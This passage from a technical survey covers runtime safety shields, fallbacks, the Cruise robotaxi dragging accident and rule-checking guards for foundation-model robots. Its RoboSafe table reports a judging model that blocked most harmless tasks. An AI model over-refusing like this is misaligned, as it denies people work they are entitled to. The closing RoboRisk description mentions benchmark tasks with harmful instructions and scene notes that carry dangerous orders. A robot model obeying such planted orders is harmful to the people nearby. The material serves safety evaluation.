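|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval belief | 25.5 (20–32) | 21.5 | 53 | 5.5 (3–10) | 80.5 | 14 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 (21–33) | 26.5 | 47 | 8.5 (5–13) | 86 | 5.5 |
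| Point-estimate belief | 35.5 (29–43) | 15.5 | 49 | 16 (11–22) | 52.5 | 31.5 |
| Latest label only | 8.5 (5–13) | 91.5 | 0 | 1 (0–4) | 99 | 0 |
| Support-based | 9 (5–14) | 91 | 0 | 1 (0–4) | 99 | 0 |

The point-estimate shield tracks a single belief and treats the measured error rates as exact. The sampled shield tracks up to 500 beliefs drawn from inside the intervals, but it has no guarantee because it can miss the worst case. In the taxiing task, the support-based shield could not rule out failure from any starting point, and it stopped nearly every run at the start.

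In the obstacle task, the interval shield failed less often than the point-estimate shield, by a margin too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, the robot finished less than half as many runs with the interval shield. When the researchers instead chose error rates within the intervals to cause as many failures as possible, the gap narrowed to 7.5% for the interval shield and 12% for the point-estimate shield, which could be due to chance.

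The taxiing result is weaker than it looks. A gap of 10 percentage points between two sets of 200 runs has a margin of error of about 9 points. Picking each shield's best threshold after seeing the results adds a further bias, since the lowest of several noisy figures tends to be too low. Comparing the two shields at the same thresholds shows how unstable the gap is:

| Threshold | Interval belief: failed | Stuck | Finished | Point estimate: failed | Stuck | Finished |
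|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 | 36 | 1 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 26.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the two shields failed about equally often. The interval shield failed more often at 0.95 than at 0.90, although a stricter threshold should normally prevent failures, which suggests that sampling error is large enough to reverse the order. In further taxiing runs with different interval widths, the interval shield failed in 27% of runs at its best setting and finished 53.5%, while the point-estimate shield failed in 29.5% at its best setting and finished 70%. For a task like this one, the point-estimate shield seems the better starting point unless a failure is much worse than a stop.

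The extra machinery is unnecessary when the labels already identify the state. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with 82 states and 82 labels, every shield that the researchers could run failed in at most 3% of runs and never got stuck. The interval shield was too slow to run on this task or on a refuelling task with 344 states. The refuelling task also had too many possible lists for the support-based shield. At its safest setting in that task, the point-estimate shield never failed but got stuck in 84% of runs. A shield that used only the latest label could finish 97% of runs if the designer accepted failures in the other 3%.

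Even for the taxiing model, the interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision on a server processor, compared with 21 for the sampled version and about 0.01 for the point-estimate shield. A small robot might not have that much computing power to spare.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested a conformal shield on the taxiing task. For this comparison they used the network trained on simulated Turtlebot4 images, so the figures differ from those above:

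| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Conformal | 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Interval belief | threshold 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Point-estimate belief | threshold 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At high confidence, the conformal shield avoids failures mainly by stopping the robot. The belief-based shields offer settings between the conformal shield's two extremes, probably because they remember earlier images and distinguish likely states from unlikely ones. The published margins of error for these shields are about 10 percentage points either way, which fits 100 runs rather than the 200 the paper reports. With margins this wide, it means little that the interval shield finished 22% of runs and the conformal shield 25%, but the two conformal settings differ by far more than chance would explain.

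Both kinds of shield had favourable conditions in these tests. The conformal shield received sets drawn from the same data that described the network's performance, and the true error rates in the simulations always lay inside the intervals the belief-based shields used. Neither condition is certain to hold on a real taxiway.

### When the controller changes what the camera sees

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used for calibration and the data that arrive in operation. One source of shift is the controller itself, because its actions determine which states the system visits. Suppose that a conformal network has these coverage rates:

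| | Coverage | Share of calibration images | Share of images while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the line | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Near the edge | 79% | 20% | 50% |
| Overall coverage | | 95% | 89% |

The network is the same in both columns, but a controller that drifts more than expected reduces overall coverage from 95% to 89%. A good shield could raise overall coverage by keeping the robot near the line. Even then, coverage near the edge, where a wrong command does the most harm, would still be 79%.

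A designer could set a separate cutoff for each true state, so that every state has the promised coverage regardless of how often the robot visits it. This takes much more data. If the 825 calibration images were spread evenly over 15 states, each state would have 55. For 99.5% confidence, the cutoff would be the 56th smallest of 55 scores, which doesn't exist, so the network would have to include every state in every set. In *Neuro-Symbolic Bridge*, a research project on connecting learned perception to symbolic control, Ivanov, Ruchkin and colleagues also start from the observation that errors vary across the state space. They search for a way to divide it into regions that keeps the error bounds tight.

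Interval-belief shields largely avoid this problem because they use a separate error rate for each true state. TaxiNet's error rate for the far left stays the same even if the robot goes there more often. This argument is weaker when one state covers a range of situations. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that perception changes continuously with the true position, while the model has only a limited number of states. If one state covers obstacles 20 to 30 metres away, the network may miss many more at 30 metres than at 20, so a different driving style can change the state's error rate by changing which distances are common. They estimate how performance varies within each state and widen the intervals to account for it. In tests of automatic braking, partly in a driving simulator, their models were conservative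 enough, while simpler ones were not.

The shift is harder to handle when other people react to the controller. Pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so data about their movements apply only to the driving style that produced them. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, change the driving style in stages:

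1. Start with a margin around each pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough for any permitted driving style, say 2 metres.
2. Drive with this margin and record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths.
3. Compute the conformal cutoff from these records, say 1.2 metres.
4. Add an allowance for how much the next driving style could change the pedestrians' movements, say 0.3 metres, and use the new margin of 1.5 metres in the next round.

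The allowance is the size of the change in driving multiplied by a limit on how strongly pedestrians respond to it. The guarantee depends on that limit, which is easy to set in a simulation but hard to establish for real pedestrians. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of allowance for controllers with barrier functions.

Another correction gives more weight to calibration examples that the new controller is more likely to encounter. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are difficult to compute in practice, especially for data with many dimensions. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that a guarantee of this type may hold only on average over many possible calibration sets, and the one set a team has could be an unlucky one. For systems that engineers retrain repeatedly,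 *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies coverage after the system and its surroundings have stopped changing each other, which offers no protection during earlier rounds.

### When the error rates themselves change

New conditions can also change how often the network misclassifies the same state. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

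Intervals from pooled data can hide such a difference. In an equal mixture of bright and dark images, TaxiNet's accuracy would be about 72.6%. With 2,000 images, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2 points either side of that figure and contain neither the bright accuracy nor the dark one. Collecting more images of both kinds would narrow the interval around a figure that is wrong for each kind. Scarbro and Mangal present their intervals as partial protection against changed error rates, but the width of a confidence interval reflects how many images the team has, not how much the light may change.

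Watson and colleagues use a separate table of error rates for each condition. A shield could do the same and use a light sensor to pick the table, if the sensor is reliable. Without a reliable sensor, it could use intervals wide enough to cover both conditions, but the robot would then get stuck more often. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) let the amount of doubt vary with features such as travel speed and the sensors in use. They tested the idea both in theory and on real aircraft.

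These methods still need data from each condition. If a team has never collected images in fog, it has no error rates for fog, and a wider interval would be a guess. The controller then needs to detect when it has left the conditions its data covers, so that it can switch to its fallback instead of relying on the old error rates.

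## Choosing what happens when no action is allowed

When a shield blocks every action in simulation, researchers record the run as stuck and start the next one. A real vehicle would still be on the taxiway and would need a fallback. Scarbro and colleagues mention several fallbacks, including taking another reading, halting, and alerting a human operator, but don't study them. Which one is suitable depends partly on why the controller ran out of actions.

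### How a controller runs out of actions

One cause is a shield that checks too few steps ahead. Suppose a robot that can't stop or turn round reaches a tunnel, and its first step inside would put it 20 steps from a hole. If the shield checks the five steps after each action, it lets the robot enter and keep going until the hole is six steps away. Then it blocks the only action left. A shield that checked 20 steps would have blocked the robot at the entrance, where it could still take another route. Scarbro and colleagues construct a case in which an action that passes the check leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

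A longer look-ahead isn't always better, though. If even the safest driving carries a 0.1% risk per step, the risk over 100 steps is about 9.5%, and a shield with a 6% threshold would block every action from the start. Scarbro and colleagues note that systems like the taxiing aircraft are often certain to fail if they run forever, so an unlimited look-ahead would be useless for them.

Uncertainty about the state can also leave a robot with no allowed action. In the taxiing tests, the shield for known states always allowed at least one action. The robot got stuck only when its network output a set of possible states that had no safe action in common, such as "far left or far right". The next image may free a robot stuck in this way, but it won't help a robot in the tunnel.

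Rules can also conflict. In the earlier braking example, a car doing 15 m/s has to brake at 3.5 m/s² or more when it is 25 metres from an obstacle. If another rule forbids braking harder than 3 m/s² because a lorry is close behind, no command satisfies both. The designer could prevent most such conflicts by computing the barrier function as if the brakes could manage only 3 m/s². The filter would then start to slow the car 52.5 metres from the obstacle instead of 33.75. This doesn't help if the obstacle first appears 25 metres away, so the designer still has to decide which rule takes priority.

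*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives conditions under which several barrier rules always have a common solution. The computer must still find that solution in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* notes that it is hard to guarantee how long the calculation will take for machines whose motion depends on their commands in a complicated way. If the answer is late, the machine has no command, just as when no action is allowed.

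### Deadlock

A robot can also stop short of its goal while its filter still allows many actions. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives a simple example of a robot that can move in any direction on a flat surface. Its goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 metres is centred 3 metres north of the goal. The controller treats avoiding the obstacle as a hard constraint and progress towards the goal as a soft one.

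A barrier filter added to an ordinary goal-seeking controller has the same problem. Let $x$ be the robot's distance east of the goal and $y$ its distance north, and suppose that the controller proposes the velocity

$$u = (-6x,\; -y)$$

This reduces the east-west distance much faster than the north-south distance. On the northern edge of the obstacle, at $(0, 4.5)$, the controller outputs a velocity of 4.5 m/s due south. The filter removes all of it because it points into the obstacle, so the robot stops.

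A small push doesn't free the robot. If it is 10 degrees further round the obstacle, the filtered command slides it back towards the northern edge at about 0.76 m/s, because the pull towards $x = 0$ is strong. In the simulation by Reis and colleagues, a robot that started 4 metres east and 4 metres north of the goal also got stuck there, even though the straight line from its start to the goal misses the obstacle by about 0.6 metres.

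Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that such stopping points don't depend on how quickly the filter lets the robot approach the obstacle, but changing the goal-seeking controller can help. With $u = (-x, -y)$, the robot in the example would slide away from the northern edge at about 0.52 m/s and continue round the obstacle. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, automate this kind of tuning, and in their experiments it removed stopping points that attract the robot. With an obstacle to go round, the best possible result is a single stopping point that any small disturbance will move the robot away from. Some obstacle shapes rule out even that. Mestres and colleagues describe one that traps the robot from some starting points, whichever goal-seeking controller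 the designer picks.

A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from settling at its target. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with two state variables and one straight-line limit. Each system always returned to its target without the filter, but some oscillated or drifted further and further away when the filter was added, even though they never broke the limit.

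A fallback that starts only when the set of allowed actions is empty would miss all these cases. The controller also needs to check progress, for example with a timer that calls a route planner if the robot hasn't moved closer to its goal in ten seconds.

### Rapid switching

When a system operates close to a limit, small changes in the state can switch a constraint on and off repeatedly. The resulting jerky commands reduce performance and wear out motors and brakes.

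Two controllers can alternate in the same way. In the earlier Simplex example, the monitor takes control from the learned controller when a car doing 15 m/s is about 21 metres from a wall. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the car is 19.55 metres away and doing 14.4 m/s. At that speed, the hand-over distance is 19.46 metres. If the monitor used the same limit for taking control and returning it, it would immediately return control to the learned controller, which could accelerate and trigger another takeover.

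The earlier advice to set a stricter limit for returning control addresses this. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, notes that returning control early makes more use of the high-performance controller but increases the risk of frequent switching. Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period that one controller must stay in charge. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses one to ensure the vehicle has settled before the learned controller returns, because switching too often can destabilise a system even if each controller is stable on its own. The minimum should apply only to switches back to the learned controller. If the learned controller also had a minimum period, the monitor might have to wait to intervene while the car approached the wall.

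### Comparing the fallbacks

Every fallback relies on facts about the world, and some module has to supply them.

| Fallback | What must be true | What supplies the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The machine can stop in time, and standing there is safe | The symbolic module's braking model, and the neural module's report of what is around and under the machine |
| Take another reading | Waiting is safe, and the new reading adds information | The motion model, and tests of whether successive errors are independent |
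| Hand over to a person | The person has enough time and an accurate view | Measured reaction times, and the cameras and alerts in the interface |
| Switch to a verified controller | It can still keep the machine safe from the true state | The state estimate, ideally from separate sensors |
| Relax the lowest-ranked rule | Breaking that rule does little harm in this situation | The ranking in the symbolic module, and the neural module's report of the situation |

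Stopping is often the best choice for a slow ground robot. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) keeps in reserve a sequence of decelerating commands that would bring the robot to a known safe standstill. If the filter finds such a sequence at the first step, it can guarantee safety from then on. This method requires a place where the vehicle can safely stay stopped, which an aircraft in flight doesn't have.

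Braking can cause a collision. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, analysed hard braking by Zoox's robotaxis and concluded that they had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users (people who aren't in a vehicle, such as pedestrians and cyclists), three of which caused injuries. In March 2025 Zoox filed a recall because its software could react too cautiously and brake harder than necessary.

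If an image is doubtful, a stationary machine can easily take another reading. In the taxiing model, the robot moves forward at every step whatever action it takes, so it can't wait for a better image. Even when the machine is stationary, another reading may repeat the error, as in the earlier case of glare.

Handing the decision to a person works well for a loan application, which can usually wait a day. But even an attentive driver takes about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to studies cited in an investigation of the Cruise accident described below. A car doing 15 m/s travels 30 to 45 metres in that time. Uber's test car in Tempe alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact. A vehicle needs another fallback unless it can stay safe by itself until the person is ready.

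*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a verified controller has to take over while the true state is still recoverable, and that inertia and delays can make it miss that moment. If no action was allowed because the state estimate was too uncertain, a verified controller that uses the same estimate has the same problem. It needs either its own sensors or a manoeuvre that is safe in every state the system might be in.

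Relaxing a rule makes the most sense when rules conflict. If the choice is between hitting a pedestrian and braking uncomfortably hard, the comfort rule should give way. Relaxing a rule to escape deadlock is riskier. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) criticises one published method for modifying the safety constraints, because a robot deadlocked at the edge of the safe set may then leave it. A designer can also relax a shield by raising its risk threshold. In the earlier table for the taxiing robot, a robot that might be far left or far right has no allowed action at a threshold of 0.06 but is allowed to go straight at 0.1. The higher threshold doesn't make going straight safer, so someone should decide in advance how much extra risk is acceptable and how often.

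The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists requirements for a safety filter, including a fallback for when optimisation fails, fresh state estimates, and justified limits on the errors in those estimates. These requirements are connected because a fallback that stops the system based on a wrong state estimate can injure someone.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both and drew lessons for designers.

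The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
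| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The car detects abnormal wheel rotation and begins its final stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

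The robotaxi moved about 20 feet (6 metres) after its first stop, at up to 12 km/h. Exponent traces this to a short chain of errors:

1. Just before impact, the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors used for tracking. Only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view.
2. The collision detection system used these tracking data to locate the impact. It concluded that the car had hit something with its side, although it had hit her with its front bumper.
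3. The car treated a side impact as less severe. It therefore chose to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly. The system didn't accept its position as a suitable place to stop, so it drove on.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. The pull-over manoeuvre was a fallback, meant to take the car out of traffic after a collision. It was appropriate only if nobody was under the car and the car wasn't already where it needed to be. Neither condition was met, but the collision detection system failed to identify the person under the car, and the map wrongly indicated that the car still had to move. The detection system classified impacts as front, rear, left or right, so it had no category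 for a person under the car.

The car had also lost the pedestrian's classification, but this didn't change the manoeuvre. After a collision, the system treated everything that wasn't a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user, so an unclassified object got the same response as a pedestrian. This was a sensible default for uncertainty about the label, but the system had no equally cautious default for uncertainty about her position.

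Koopman argues that the car should have used its tracking history. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, until shortly before it hit her, and a person who has just disappeared at the front bumper is probably still nearby. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the system detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. A wheel-slip check that wasn't designed to find people ended the manoeuvre. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

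The car stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if it blocks traffic. The evidence strongly supports this. Remote staff connected within five seconds, and when emergency responders arrived, they asked for the car to stay where it was so that they could free her. Staying put also required much less knowledge than pulling over, because the car would have needed to know only that it could briefly block a city lane without causing a worse accident.

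The initial impact is more open to dispute. Exponent calculates that braking 0.78 seconds before the collision would have avoided it, but concludes that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have reacted in time. Koopman replies that the car had enough information to expect trouble earlier. It was tracking a pedestrian trapped between lanes of traffic, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The two analyses largely agree on the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

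California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later in a separate dispute over disclosure. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had failed to tell regulators explicitly about the dragging, but found no proof that the staff intended to mislead them.

The published reports don't establish which of these parts were learned. Exponent says that the system used a deep-learning model to predict other road users' movements, but much of the text on perception and collision detection is redacted. A neural network may have produced the tracking data, and the choice between an emergency stop and a pull-over looks like an explicit rule, but both are guesses. The case still shows how a fallback can fail when it receives a wrong description of the world, whichever technology produced it.

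Cruise updated its software and filed a recall in November 2023. Zoox reported a related problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a stopped or very slow Zoox vehicle could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off. The recall was prompted by an incident in San Francisco on 8 May 2025, when a person on an electric scooter ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it (Carrier Management, 2025). The robotaxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries. Cruise's software had also lost track of a person who was still there. The Zoox recall report doesn't say whether the tracking was learned either.

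### Questions to ask about a fallback

A team can put these questions to any proposed fallback before it tests the complete system:

1. **What triggers it?** An empty set of actions doesn't reveal a deadlock, and a trigger that depends on a network may fail together with that network.
2. **Which facts does it rely on, and which module supplies each one?** "Pull over" needs a clear path, nobody under the car and a correct map.
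3. **Could the original problem have corrupted those facts?** A collision can hide a person from the sensors that the next manoeuvre depends on.
4. **What happens if a fact is missing?** Losing track of a pedestrian should count as "position unknown", with a cautious response of its own.
5. **How long does it take, and what keeps the machine safe until then?** Include the time a person needs to understand the situation.
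6. **Can someone still correct it afterwards?** A car that waits can pull over a minute later, but nobody can undo an injury caused by moving too soon.
7. **When does normal control return?** Name who or what decides, and state the limit or waiting time that applies.
8. **How often will it run?** If the controller gets stuck in one run out of five, the fallback is part of normal operation and needs as much testing as the main controller.
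9. **What takes over if the fallback fails too?** In the Cruise accident, it was a check for abnormal wheel rotation, four seconds after the car had started to drag the pedestrian.

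## Putting rule checks around robots run by foundation models

The taxiing robot chooses among three actions, and its neural module outputs two labels. A growing number of robots instead use a foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as GPT or Claude. The model takes an instruction in words and camera images as input, and writes a plan as sentences or program code.

This makes the symbolic module's job harder. Software can compute a shield for the taxiing robot by checking all 45 state-action pairs, but nobody can list every object a household robot might pick up or every instruction it might receive. The rules also depend on what objects are, not just where they are. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in a bowl of water. Enforcing a rule against this requires identifying the phone and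 the water in the bowl, usually by having another large model interpret an image.

*RoboSafe* (2025) uses the example of turning on a microwave, which is safe if there is food inside and dangerous if there is a metal fork. Its guard checks each action in four steps:

1. A vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and returns text) lists the visible objects and their properties, such as material and sharpness.
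2. The software retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of safe and risky actions.
3. The model uses them to write conditions as Python code, for example that the robot must not be holding a knife, fork or hammer.
4. The computer runs the code and blocks the action if it violates a condition.

The tests used a simulated household and three planning programs built on GPT-4o, an older model. The table gives averages over the three programs:

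| Guard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Rules written by people (AgentSpec) | 66% | 91% |
| A model that judges each action (ThinkSafe) | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

The rules written in advance missed most of the hazards, and the judging model blocked most of the harmless work. RoboSafe did well at both stopping hazards and allowing harmless work, but only its fourth step is exact. The model supplies the facts and also writes the rule, so if it leaves the fork off its list, the code runs correctly and still lets the microwave start.

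Translating a rule into code can go wrong even when people wrote the original. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn laboratory rules such as "do not mix with sodium hypochlorite" into records that software can enforce. Each record names the substances, the actions it covers, the condition to check and the response. On rules from sources left out of training, only 23% of the conditions exactly matched the human annotation. In simulated laboratory work, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of cases with the full system, 34.2% with a simple keyword matcher and 39.5% with an untrained translator, so the untrained translator did worse than keyword matching. A laboratory has few enough rules that a chemist could check every translation before use, which seems well worth the time.

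### A symbolic planner between perception and action

Wickramarachchi and colleagues put a symbolic planner between the model that describes the scene and the controller that moves the robot. For the screw-fastening robot described earlier, the planner splits the job into five actions (pick up the screw, align it, insert it, tighten it, verify the torque) and checks each one against the rules before the controller receives it.

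The planner can catch a wrong tool, a wrong order of actions or too much torque, but any error in the screw's thread size, which the vision model estimates from an image, carries over into the plan. The robot partly makes up for this by stopping if the torque rises too steeply as the screw turns, which suggests that the threads have crossed. A screw of the wrong size would probably bind too, and the force sensor would detect that even if the vision model had the size wrong. Wickramarachchi and colleagues present a proposal and report no experiments.

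*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar division on simulated household tasks, such as heating food and putting it away. A vision-language model first explores the rooms and builds a list of facts. An object's location goes on the list only if several viewpoints support it or the robot confirms it by touching the object. The planner then works from a file that gives the preconditions and effects of every action. To put an apple in the fridge, for example, the robot must be holding the apple and the fridge must be open. As the language model writes its plan, the software rules out any next word that couldn't lead to an action whose preconditions are met, and a search compares the plans that remain.

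The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on two sets of tasks:

| Method | VirtualHome (200 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks each action from the images | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Model plans from the list of facts | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| The same, with preconditions enforced | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| The same, with search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Preconditions and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

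Enforcing the preconditions was nearly enough for the shorter VirtualHome tasks. In ALFWorld, where a plan could take up to 30 actions, the robot also needed the search, because a plan can fail to reach the goal even if every action in it is possible.

Averaged over three model sizes, the full system failed in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 5.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Albinhassan and colleagues traced all of the VirtualHome failures, and 4.5 of the 5.5 percentage points in ALFWorld, to a wrong or incomplete list of facts. Typically the model had missed something small, like a fork that blended into the tabletop.

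These failures left tasks unfinished, but the same mistake could do more damage under a safety rule. If the fork is missing from the list, a precondition such as "the robot is holding the fork" fails, and the robot does nothing. But a prohibition such as "don't start the microwave if there is metal inside" no longer applies, so the robot may start the microwave with the fork in it. Designers can avoid this by rewriting the prohibition as a precondition, so that the microwave may start only if the robot has looked inside and identified everything there as safe to heat. The robot will then no longer treat a microwave it hasn't checked as empty, but it will refuse more often and can still mistake a metal container for a ceramic one.

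A planner can also allow for uncertainty about a fact. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a vision-language model often wrongly reports that a robot is holding a book, because the book is near the gripper in the image. A planner that treats the report as true sends the robot to the shelf with nothing to put down. A planner that allows for both possibilities has the robot try to place the book on the shelf, then go to fetch it and repeat the placement. That plan works in both cases, but only because trying to put down a book that isn't there does no harm. A robot that might be holding a pan of hot oil should look again before trying to put it down.

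### Learned predicates with written rules

A predicate is a statement about particular objects that can be true or false, such as "the scissors are close to the person". *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NEUPRO, a system in which experts write the safety rules and a trained network evaluates the predicates. An existing object detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects in an image. A small network then gives each predicate a truth value between 0 and 1, and a rule engine combines the values.

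Suppose a rule says that holding something sharp close to a person is unsafe. If the network assigns a truth value of 0.95 to "the robot is holding the scissors" and 0.90 to "the scissors are close to the person", the engine multiplies them to get 0.86 for the violation. When several objects could break the same rule, the engine takes roughly the highest value. The output shows the rule and the predicates behind it, so an engineer can see why the system classified a scene as unsafe.

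The training labels can be limited to whether each rule is satisfied, which leaves room for reasoning shortcuts. If every training image with a person in it showed the scissors close to that person, the network could learn to detect whether a person is visible instead of whether the scissors are close. Ye and colleagues tested eight predicates directly, and NEUPRO judged them more accurately than two vision-language models did, but five test images per predicate are too few to rule out a shortcut. Their transfer test is more reassuring because predicates learned in one task stayed accurate for new objects and in other tasks, where a wrong meaning would be more likely to cause errors.

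NEUPRO correctly classified 92% to 100% of scenes across seven kinds of hazard photographed with a real robot. Ordinary classifiers trained separately for each hazard scored 79% to 98%. With all seven hazards together, NEUPRO scored 92% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 55%, whether or not its prompt included the rules. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and the strongest current models might come much closer to NEUPRO's accuracy.

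Another test compared a cup held above a laptop, which is unsafe, with a towel in the same place, which is fine. Without the rules, Qwen3.5-9B labelled every hard object and 96% of soft ones safe, so it barely distinguished between them. NEUPRO got every case right because its rules combine an object's position with background knowledge about which objects are hard.

A check like this could catch a planner's proposal to hold scissors next to someone, however plausible the plan sounded. It would still miss hazards that no expert had written down, and no rule about scissors can apply if Grounding DINO doesn't detect them. Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on single still images, without connecting it to a moving robot. A still image can't show whether a cup is sliding towards the edge of a table, and with an error rate of 8% per image, errors would accumulate quickly over a task with many checks.

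### Rules with probabilities, and doubt about the robot itself

The Constitutional Controller by Kohaut and colleagues replaces yes-or-no facts with probabilities. Its planner is an ordinary route-finding program, not a language model, although a language model could help write its rules. In the flight tests, a small drone flew back and forth between two pads, passing coloured blocks. It had to avoid flying over red blocks, keep a distance from yellow ones, and fly slower than 0.8 m/s over green ones.

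For each point on the map, the software calculates how likely the drone is to satisfy all three rules there. In the paper's example, a point has a 20% chance of lying over a red block. The point is probably far enough from the yellow blocks, and the drone is flying slowly. The probability of compliance is therefore about 80%, and nearly all of the doubt comes from the red block.

The second part is a learned model of the drone's own inaccuracy, which Kohaut and colleagues call self-doubt. They recorded test flights with an accurate tracking system and trained a network to predict how far the drone strays from its intended position, depending on its speed, its heading and the settings of its flight controller. The software then averages compliance over the places where the drone might really end up:

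$$P_\theta(x) = \int P(\text{compliant at } x')\;\delta(x' \mid x, \theta)\; dx'$$

Here $x$ is the intended position, $x'$ the actual one, and $\delta$ the learned distribution of errors under flying conditions $\theta$.

Suppose the drone plans to pass 30 centimetres from a yellow block and must stay at least 10 centimetres away. If its typical error (the standard deviation) is 5 centimetres at low speed, it will almost never come too close. If the error grows to 20 centimetres at high speed, it will come too close about 16% of the time. The rule and the map are the same in both cases, but in the second the drone should slow down or take another route.

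Kohaut and colleagues compared the Constitutional Controller with an earlier controller that used the same rules without self-doubt, flying 15 trips at each of three fixed speeds. The earlier controller always took the short route between the yellow blocks. It crashed on 11 of the 15 trips at the highest speed, 1 m/s, and on none of the slower trips. The Constitutional Controller switched to safer routes and never crashed. Fifteen clean trips at the highest speed are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 18%, but the difference between 0 and 11 crashes is too large to be chance.

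Despite the name, the rules here are soft constraints. The route planner minimises

$$\sum_{x \in \text{route}} \bigl(-\alpha \ln P_\theta(x) + \text{travel time}\bigr)$$

with $\alpha = 2$ in the tests. A point with 84% compliance adds 0.35 to the cost of a route and one with 99% adds 0.02, so a risky route can win if it saves enough time. At 0.5 m/s the controller avoided a gap that the earlier one flew through safely every time, and Kohaut and colleagues note that a lower $\alpha$ would make it accept such risks.

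The uncertainty estimate covers errors in the drone's flight but not errors in detecting the blocks. A segmentation model, SAM 2, found the blocks in an overhead image, and the researchers set the uncertainty about their positions by hand. If SAM 2 had missed a yellow block, the map would have shown free space there, and accounting for uncertainty in the drone's steering would not have corrected the map.

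### RoboRisk and LEASH

No one has tried any of those designs on the strongest foundation models. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark for that purpose, RoboRisk, with 92 tasks for a simulated robot arm and 13 for a physical one. Some tasks have harmful instructions, such as putting a phone in water. Others have harmless instructions but need a careful route, such as carrying a cup to a coaster with a laptop in between. In the remaining tasks, something changes partway (a cat jumps into the basket), a written note in the scene contains a dangerous order, or the robot has to remember an earlier fact such as an allergy.

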